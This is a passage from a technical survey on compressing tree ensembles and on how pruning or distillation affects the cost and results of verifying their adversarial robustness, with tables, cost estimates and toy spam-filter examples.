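With 99 examples and α = 0.20, split conformal prediction sets τ to the 80th smallest score. If a new input comes from the same source as these examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being at most τ.

PINE guarantees that F and G give the same label to every input in the region, so a new input gets the same label from both models with probability at least 1 − α. Both guarantees hold only if the solver finishes its search, which it did in all the main experiments.

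The next table shows how many of the 30 trees remained after pruning. The last column gives the share of test inputs whose predicted label did not change at α = 0.8.

| Dataset | Trees left, FIPE | Trees left, α = 0.05 | Trees left, α = 0.8 | Time, FIPE | Time, α = 0.8 | Same label, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.2 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 45 s | 0.5 s | 98.2% |
| COMPAS | 12.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 12 s | 0.3 s | 100.0% |
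| Diabetes | 24.8 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 43 s | 12 s | 98.3% |
| Census income | 23.6 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 75 s | 9 s | 100.0% |
| Spam | 29.2 | 28.2 | 15.4 | 876 s | 6 s | 99.4% |

On average over the 12 datasets, PINE removed 45% of the trees at α = 0.05 and 68% at α = 0.8. At α = 0.8, it left 99.15% of test labels unchanged, so average accuracy changed by at most 0.85 percentage points. But this setting guarantees agreement for as little as 20% of new inputs, so most of the observed agreement was not guaranteed.

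PINE is also slower and less effective on deeper trees. When Yajima and Matsui increased the depth of the 30 trees from 2 to 5 at α = 0.8, the average time rose from 4 seconds to over 15 minutes, and the share of trees removed fell from 67% to 34%. At depth 5, PINE removed at most 1% of the trees on half the datasets.

### When a perturbed input leaves the region

A small change can take an input out of PINE's region because the score jumps when a feature crosses into another bin. Suppose τ is 4 and a feature has a bin boundary at 0.50. An input with a value of 0.49 belongs to a combination of bins with probability 0.20, so its score is 1.6. Raising the value to 0.51 moves the input to a combination with probability 0.001 and a score of 6.9. This score is above τ, so F and G may now disagree.

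The probability guarantee doesn't cover attacks, because it applies to new inputs from the same source as the calibration data, and an attacker chooses an input because it produces the wrong label. PINE achieves its extra compression by simplifying F's decision boundaries outside the region, so F could still be vulnerable there even if G is proved robust. Yajima and Matsui did not test perturbed inputs.

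A verifier could check beforehand whether a perturbation ball lies inside the region. In the L-infinity norm, each feature can move to a few adjacent bins independently of the others. The score is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, and these pairs form a tree, so dynamic programming along that tree can find the highest score in the ball. For 57 features with four bins each, this takes about 900 steps. If the highest score is at most τ, any proof about G in that ball also holds for F.

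If part of the ball lies outside, the proof rules out only attacks that are plausible under the probability model. That may be enough when implausible inputs are impossible, like the contradictory COMPAS record, but not when an attacker can submit unusual values. An attack on G is easier to check, because running F on the same input shows whether it also works on F.

### PACE and uncertain predictions

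FIPE and PINE can use only the trees already in F. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) adds new trees before pruning. It first solves the linear program that minimises the sum of the tree weights. The solution shows which inputs on the list are hardest to label correctly with the current trees. PACE trains a new tree with more weight on those inputs, adds it to the pool, and repeats until it finds no tree that improves the solution. It then chooses as few trees as possible from the enlarged pool. In both phases, after each solution, it searches for inputs where the result disagrees with F and adds them to the list.

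PACE guarantees that F and G give the same label to every input that meets two conditions:

- F's winning class leads every other class by more than a chosen confidence threshold.
- The input is plausible enough according to an isolation forest, a model that detects outliers by how few random splits separate them from other data.

If both thresholds are zero, the guarantee covers the whole input space, apart from exact ties.

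A positive confidence threshold weakens the guarantee that a robustness proof for G provides about F. In the toy filter, the smallest attack on the message at (0.60, 0.50) lowers x₁ to 0.50, where F's score is −0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, G may label the whole rectangle containing that point as spam. The nearest input that G must label as not spam is then (0.50, 0.35), where F's score is −0.9. A verifier could therefore report an r* of 0.15 for G, although F's r* is 0.10. The proof for G shows only that no plausible input in the ball makes F predict another class with a lead above the threshold.

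Akkerman and colleagues compressed random forests of 100 depth-2 trees, setting both thresholds to 0.1. The "pruning only" columns show results for the same method without new trees.

| Dataset | Trees left, pruning only | Time | Trees left, PACE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 8 s | 3 | 1,238 s |
| COMPAS | 2 | 2 s | 2 | 8 s |
| Diabetes | 4 | 14 s | 3 | 617 s |
| HTRU2 | 4 | 11 s | 3 | 98 s |
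| House prices | 6 | 1,612 s | 6 | 4,650 s |
| Spam | 7 | 52 s | 5 | 2,314 s |

They do not report test accuracy, which can change when the thresholds are above zero. Much of the compression came from the thresholds. On the FICO credit data, PACE kept 58 of 100 trees when it had to preserve every label, but only 3 with a confidence threshold of 0.1. The additional 55 trees were needed only for inputs where F was uncertain, and a robustness proof has to cover those inputs too.

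With both thresholds at zero, Akkerman and colleagues compared PACE with FIPE on ensembles of 50 stumps. PACE produced the smaller ensemble for 6 of 11 forests and 8 of 11 AdaBoost models. For house prices, it reduced the forest to 9 trees in about 20 minutes, while FIPE reduced it to 14 in 13 seconds. For the diabetes AdaBoost model, PACE left one new tree and FIPE left 23. The new tree was presumably much larger than a stump, because if each stump casts a simple vote and one stump could reproduce all of F's labels, F would already contain such a stump and FIPE would have kept only that one. The number of trees can therefore exaggerate how much a model has shrunk.

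### How many inputs repay the cost

Compression takes place once, while verification takes time for every input. If compression takes T seconds and verifying one input takes t_F seconds with F and t_G with G, compression saves time when the number of inputs N satisfies

N > T / (t_F − t_G).

The tenfold speedup from verifying G instead of F in the next table is an assumption, because none of the four studies measured verification times. The compression times are FIPE's for ensembles of 1,000 trees.

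| Dataset | Test inputs | Break-even if t_F = 0.1 s | t_F = 1 s | t_F = 10 s | t_F = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 137 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 17 |
| FICO | 2,092 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 27 |
| House prices | 2,698 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| ELEC2 | 7,695 | 290,000 | 29,000 | 2,900 | 490 |

If verifying F takes 10 seconds per input, compression saves more time than it takes within one pass through the test set on three of the four datasets. At a tenth of a second per input, it doesn't do so on any of them. Compression becomes more worthwhile when G is reused, because a G that agrees with F everywhere is valid for every radius and norm, and a binary search for r* requires about ten verification queries per input.

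For small ensembles, compression may never save time. FIPE took 43 seconds to remove about 5 of the 30 trees in Yajima and Matsui's diabetes model. MILP took 0.06 seconds per input on the 20-tree diabetes model of Chen and colleagues. At that rate, compression would save time only after about 700 inputs, even if verifying G took no time, and the whole dataset contains only 768 people.

Compression could save much more time on models that are slow to verify. For the 300-tree HIGGS model, which took MILP 68 minutes per input, even 20 hours of compression would save time overall after 18 inputs if the compressed model were quick to verify. But the search for disagreements covers the whole input space, so it also gets harder with deeper trees and with more of them. Akkerman and colleagues compared two ways of running this search on random forests of 200 trees, with depths of 5 and 7 and features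 sorted into ten bins. FIPE's search looks for the largest disagreement, while PACE's stops at the first one it finds. Within 20 hours, PACE's search finished on ten of eleven datasets, but both searches finished on only five.

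## Replacing a large ensemble with a smaller, different one

If a smaller ensemble G replaces the original F in use, only G's robustness needs to be verified, however much the two models differ. A developer can then choose G for its size and accuracy alone, which usually allows much stronger compression than preserving every prediction of F.

The smaller ensemble G will label some inputs differently from the original ensemble F, even if their accuracy is the same. With two classes, two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, if they never make the same mistake. Yajima and Matsui tested three methods that select trees for accuracy, starting from the 30-tree diabetes model. Accuracy stayed close to the original, but more predictions changed as the methods removed more trees. Some of these changes affected plausible inputs, not only unusual records. Robustness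 results for F also don't apply to G, so the developer has to verify G from scratch.

### Selecting trees and changing their weights

The simplest methods keep only some of F's trees. They score each tree on data, usually by how much it contributes to accuracy and how much its errors differ from those of the other trees. The difference in errors matters because a copy of an accurate tree adds nothing new.

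Another approach gives the trees new weights w₁, …, w_K and penalises large weights. It minimises

loss(w) + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_K|),

where the loss measures the reweighted ensemble's errors on the training data. This L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose λ is 5, and raising a tree's weight from 0 to a small value h would reduce the loss by 3h. The penalty would rise by 5h, so the best weight is 0 and the tree disappears. A penalty on the squared weights would rise only by about λh², which is negligible for small h, so it would shrink weights without removing many trees.

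The same idea can be applied to individual nodes within trees. *Lossless (and Lossy) Compression of Random Forests* (2018) describes an earlier method that treats every node as a yes/no feature, equal to 1 if the input passes through that node, and fits a linear model to these features with an L1 penalty. The paper's own lossless method stores the same trees in less memory, so the verification problem is unchanged.

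*ForestPrune* (Liu and Mazumder, 2022) cuts whole layers off the bottom of individual trees. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes and one of depth 3 has 15, so cutting four layers makes the deeper tree 17 times smaller. The algorithm typically takes seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees and datasets with tens of thousands of rows.

### Level-wise optimisation and pruning

Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, combined these ideas in a method called LOP, which removes whole trees and subtrees and adjusts the remaining leaf values. They gave verification as one of the reasons for compressing ensembles, since its cost is often exponential in an ensemble's size. Devos, Oruç and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability*, had set out what appears to be an earlier version, which works as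 follows:

1. Start at depth 0, where each subtree is a whole tree.
2. Give each subtree at the current depth a coefficient c and a constant b. For inputs that pass through the subtree's top node, its output becomes c × (leaf value) + b. For all other inputs it is 0.
3. Choose the coefficients and constants for all the subtrees together, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
4. Wherever c is 0, replace the subtree with a single leaf of value b. At depth 0, this removes the whole tree.
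5. Move down one level and repeat.

In the toy spam filter, the first round might give tree A a coefficient of 1.5 and trees B and C coefficients of 0, with all the constants at 0. Only tree A remains, and its leaf values become −0.9, +0.6 and +1.2. The second round can simplify the subtree for x₁ ≤ 0.50, which tests whether x₂ ≤ 0.70. If few training messages have x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ > 0.70, the penalty may outweigh the benefit of this test. The subtree then becomes a leaf with a value of, say, −0.8, and the filter becomes a stump that labels a message as spam if x₁ > 0.50.

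Removing a subtree makes its tree less accurate, but the other trees can compensate because the regression adjusts them at the same time. Methods that prune each tree separately don't allow this.

Devos and colleagues compared LOP with four other methods on XGBoost models for 14 two-class datasets. They allowed LOP to reduce performance on validation data by less than 0.5 percentage points. The table gives their overall results. A compression ratio of 50 means the compressed model is 50 times smaller.

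| Method | What it removes | Compression ratio | Performance lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised tree weights and refitted leaves | whole trees | 1.5 | 0 |
| Individual contribution | whole trees | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Global refinement | leaves, by merging those with similar values | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| ForestPrune | trees or subtrees at a chosen level | 33.4 | 0.4 |
| LOP | whole trees and subtrees | 50 | 0.6 |

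LOP's loss of 0.6 points exceeds the 0.5 limit, presumably because the limit applied to validation data and the final evaluation used separate test data. The paper's abstract describes LOP's compression as often 10 to 100 times better than that of competing methods. By these overall figures, LOP was about 10 times better than individual contribution and 33 times better than the L1 method, but only 1.5 times better than ForestPrune.

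*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) started with boosted ensembles of 500 trees of depth 7, with around 100,000 nodes per ensemble. For each of 25 regression datasets, its method produced a series of smaller models and selected the smallest one whose R² on validation data was within a chosen margin, from 1% to 20%, of the original's. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. The method could make ensembles more than 100 times smaller with little loss of accuracy on new data.

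Such large reductions are possible partly because the last small gain in accuracy often requires a much larger model, as Devos and colleagues observed in 2024. A developer who can accept slightly lower accuracy may therefore avoid most of the difficulty of verification.

### Training a small model on the large one's predictions

Distillation trains G to reproduce F's outputs instead of the original labels. The developer can generate as many new inputs as needed and label them with F, so the amount of labelled data no longer limits training.

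The first phase of PACE, Akkerman and colleagues' method from the previous section, is closely related to distillation because it trains new trees on F's predictions. On random forests of 100 trees of depth 2, this phase alone left 5 trees for COMPAS, 25 for diabetes and 62 for house prices. Adding the pruning phase reduced these to 2, 3 and 6. Unlike PACE, ordinary distillation doesn't guarantee any agreement with F.

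G can also be a single tree, such as the shortened born-again trees of Vidal and colleagues, which had 33 leaves on average and were almost as accurate as the original forests. If the tree replaces the forest, disagreements between the two no longer matter, and the single-tree algorithm can verify the deployed model exactly, with about 300 comparisons per input for nine features. But the developer has to build the full born-again tree first, which may be impractical for a large ensemble.

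A developer could also train a large-spread ensemble on F's predictions, which would guarantee fast verification in the L-infinity norm regardless of the number of trees. This approach seems to be untested.

### What fewer trees save

Suppose the perturbation ball reaches two leaves in every tree. Reducing an ensemble from 500 trees to 50 cuts the number of leaf combinations from 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). Checking all 2⁵⁰ combinations at a billion per second would take 13 days for a single input, so a verifier for the smaller ensemble still has to rule out most combinations without listing them.

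The saving is smaller if the remaining trees have more reachable leaves. K trees with r reachable leaves each have r^K leaf combinations, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ in every row of the next table.

| Trees | Reachable leaves per tree |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2 |
| 250 | 4 |
| 100 | 32 |
| 50 | 1,024 |

Halving the number of trees doesn't reduce the number of leaf combinations if each new tree has four reachable leaves instead of two. This can happen when a developer trains a few deep trees to replace many shallow ones, or when the smaller model has to be robust at a larger radius. Pruning can't add leaves to a tree, but it may remove only trees with one reachable leaf, which doesn't change the number of combinations. For example, if 40 of 500 trees have two reachable leaves and the rest have one, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations. A pruned ensemble of 50 trees that includes those 40 has just as many.

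The number of nodes is a poor predictor of how hard an ensemble is to verify. Reducing a 100,000-node ensemble 100-fold leaves about 1,000 nodes, which could form very different ensembles. The table's figures are for full trees, with every leaf counted as reachable.

| Trees | Depth | Leaves per tree | Leaf combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 142 | 2 | 4 | 3 × 10⁸⁵ |
| 66 | 3 | 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁹ |
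| 4 | 7 | 128 | 3 × 10⁸ |

A computer could check all the combinations of the four deep trees in under a second. The 333 stumps have the most combinations, but the feature-by-feature method verifies them quickly in the L-infinity norm. The ensembles of depth 2 and 3 have neither advantage, so they could be the hardest to verify. Akkerman and colleagues suggest that future versions of PACE could minimise the number of nodes or leaves instead of trees, because this better reflects memory use. That change could make verification harder if it led to many small trees.

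There appear to be no direct measurements of verification time before and after this kind of compression. The LOP presentation opens with the difficulty of verification, but its results cover only size and predictive performance. The closest evidence is Gerlach and colleagues' earlier finding that random forests with a tenth of the trees were 10 to more than 1,000 times faster to verify. But they trained each forest separately, and a compressed ensemble may behave differently. Pruning tends to remove redundant trees, and the remaining trees may conflict with one another more or less often than those in an ordinary forest of the same size.

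### How many randomly chosen trees are enough

Randomly sampling an ensemble's trees gives a theoretical estimate of how small the ensemble can become without losing its robustness. Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee used such samples in 1998 to explain why boosted ensembles with large margins predict well on new data. The calculation below extends their argument to all the inputs in a perturbation ball.

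First, scale F's score to lie between −1 and 1:

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x),

where each tree's output h_k(x) is between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In a majority vote, every tree outputs −1 or +1 and has the weight 1/K. A score of 0.2 then means that 60% of the trees vote for the positive class.

Now draw s trees at random, with replacement, choosing tree k with probability w_k each time. Let g(x) be the average output of the drawn trees. For any fixed input, the expected value of g(x) is f(x). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance of a large error:

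P(|g(x) − f(x)| > η) ≤ 2 exp(−sη²/2).

Both scores are constant within each cell that the thresholds cut out of the ball. With N cells, the chance of an error above η in at least one of them is at most N times the chance for a single cell. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

2N exp(−sη²/2) ≤ δ,

which gives

s ≥ (2/η²) ln(2N/δ).

If F's score stays above η throughout the ball, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled ensemble gives every input in the ball the same label as F and is therefore also robust there.

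The number of cells is at most the product of (mⱼ + 1) over all features, where mⱼ is the number of thresholds on feature j inside the ball. If ten features have three thresholds each within reach, N is at most 4¹⁰, or about a million. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

s ≥ 50 × ln(2 × 4¹⁰ / 0.01) ≈ 960 trees.

The next table shows how this number depends on the margin and the number of cells, again with δ = 0.01. The case N = 2¹⁰⁰ corresponds to 100 features that each have one threshold within reach.

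| η | Share of trees voting correctly | Trees needed, N = 4¹⁰ | Trees needed, N = 2¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 150 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 960 | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 3,800 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The formula does not depend on K, the original number of trees, so a forest of 10,000 trees could shrink to 960 and keep its robustness at this input if at least 60% of its trees vote correctly everywhere in the ball. Extending the guarantee to 1,000 such inputs at once multiplies N by 1,000, which adds only about 345 trees.

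The bound is of little use, though, for ordinary ensembles of a few hundred trees. With a margin of 0.2, it requires 960 trees to replace a 500-tree forest. Even when it allows a reduction, an ensemble of several hundred trees can still be hard to verify exactly. The bound helps mainly with very large ensembles, or with inputs where nearly all the trees agree.

Boosted models often need more draws because their trees partly cancel one another out. We scale a boosted score by dividing it by the sum of each tree's largest absolute leaf value. For the toy filter that sum is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7, so the score of −0.1 in one of its nine rectangles becomes about −0.06. Preserving that label requires an η of about 0.05, for which the formula gives about 6,000 draws from an ensemble of three trees, even though tree A alone reproduces every label.

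This gap arises because the formula covers random samples and assumes the worst case for every cell. Pruning methods choose trees deliberately and refit their weights, so they can succeed with far fewer trees. But they usually check the result only on validation data, while the sampling bound covers the whole ball. In either case, a developer can verify G directly after building it, so the bound only helps predict whether G will be robust.

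### Robustness before and after pruning

Pruning can make a model more or less robust. Suppose five stumps, each on a different feature, all vote that a message is spam. Their thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 away from the message's values. An attacker has to flip a majority of the stumps that remain after pruning.

| Stumps kept (distance to threshold) | Flips needed | r*, L-infinity | r*, L1 | r*, L0 |
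|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 3 features |
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2 features |
| 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 2 features |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 feature |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 feature |

In the L-infinity norm, the effect on robustness depends on which stumps remain. In the L0 norm, every smaller ensemble is less robust because the attacker needs to change fewer features. Trees that add nothing to accuracy can therefore still protect against an attacker who changes only a few features.

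The stump that replaced the toy filter has the same weakness. An attacker has to lower x₁ to 0.50 and x₂ to 0.70 to get a message at (0.60, 0.80) past the original filter, but only has to lower x₁ to 0.50 to get it past the stump. The message's r* stays at 0.10 in the L-infinity norm, but falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in the L1 norm and from two features to one in the L0 norm. Testing ordinary accuracy on this message would show no difference between the two models.

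Experiments with random forests suggest that tree depth affects robustness more than the number of trees does, at least in the L-infinity norm. For each size of forest, Gerlach and colleagues searched for the radius at which attacks succeed on about 10% of correctly classified inputs, so a smaller radius means a more vulnerable model. On the census, credit and fraud data, this radius tended to shrink as the trees got deeper. On a small radar dataset, depth had no clear effect. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect.

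The sampling argument may explain why the number of trees has only a weak effect on robustness. A random forest's trees are independent random draws, so two sufficiently large forests trained on the same data should have similar average votes, and so similar robustness. The result may not apply to boosted trees, which are not independent draws.

If these findings also hold for compressed models, cutting layers off deep trees could increase robustness, while removing whole trees from a large forest would barely affect it. But pruning methods also refit weights and leaf values, which can make the prediction depend heavily on a few thresholds. The separately trained forests provide no evidence about this effect.

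Evidence from boosted models is also indirect. In Einziger and colleagues' digit experiments, 100 trees of depth 4 were more robust than 20 trees of depth 10 at similar accuracy, which again favours shallow trees. Calzavara and colleagues' large-spread clothing model was smaller than the ordinary one and less robust to L1 changes. That would fit the five-stump example, but the two models were also trained differently.

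A before-and-after experiment would have to account for timeouts. Suppose a verifier proves the large ensemble F robust on 40% of the test inputs, finds attacks or errors on 20%, and runs out of time on the other 40%. For the smaller ensemble G, it finishes on every input and proves 55% robust. Verified robustness rises by 15 percentage points, but F's true robustness could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so compression may have reduced true robustness by up to 25 points. To determine whether true robustness rose or fell, the experimenter needs exact results for F on at least a sample of inputs.

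A developer choosing among several pruned models has an easier task, because all of them may be small enough to verify. Methods such as LOP can produce a range of models by varying the penalty's strength. The developer could verify each one on validation data at the required radius and select the smallest that meets the targets for accuracy and verified robustness.
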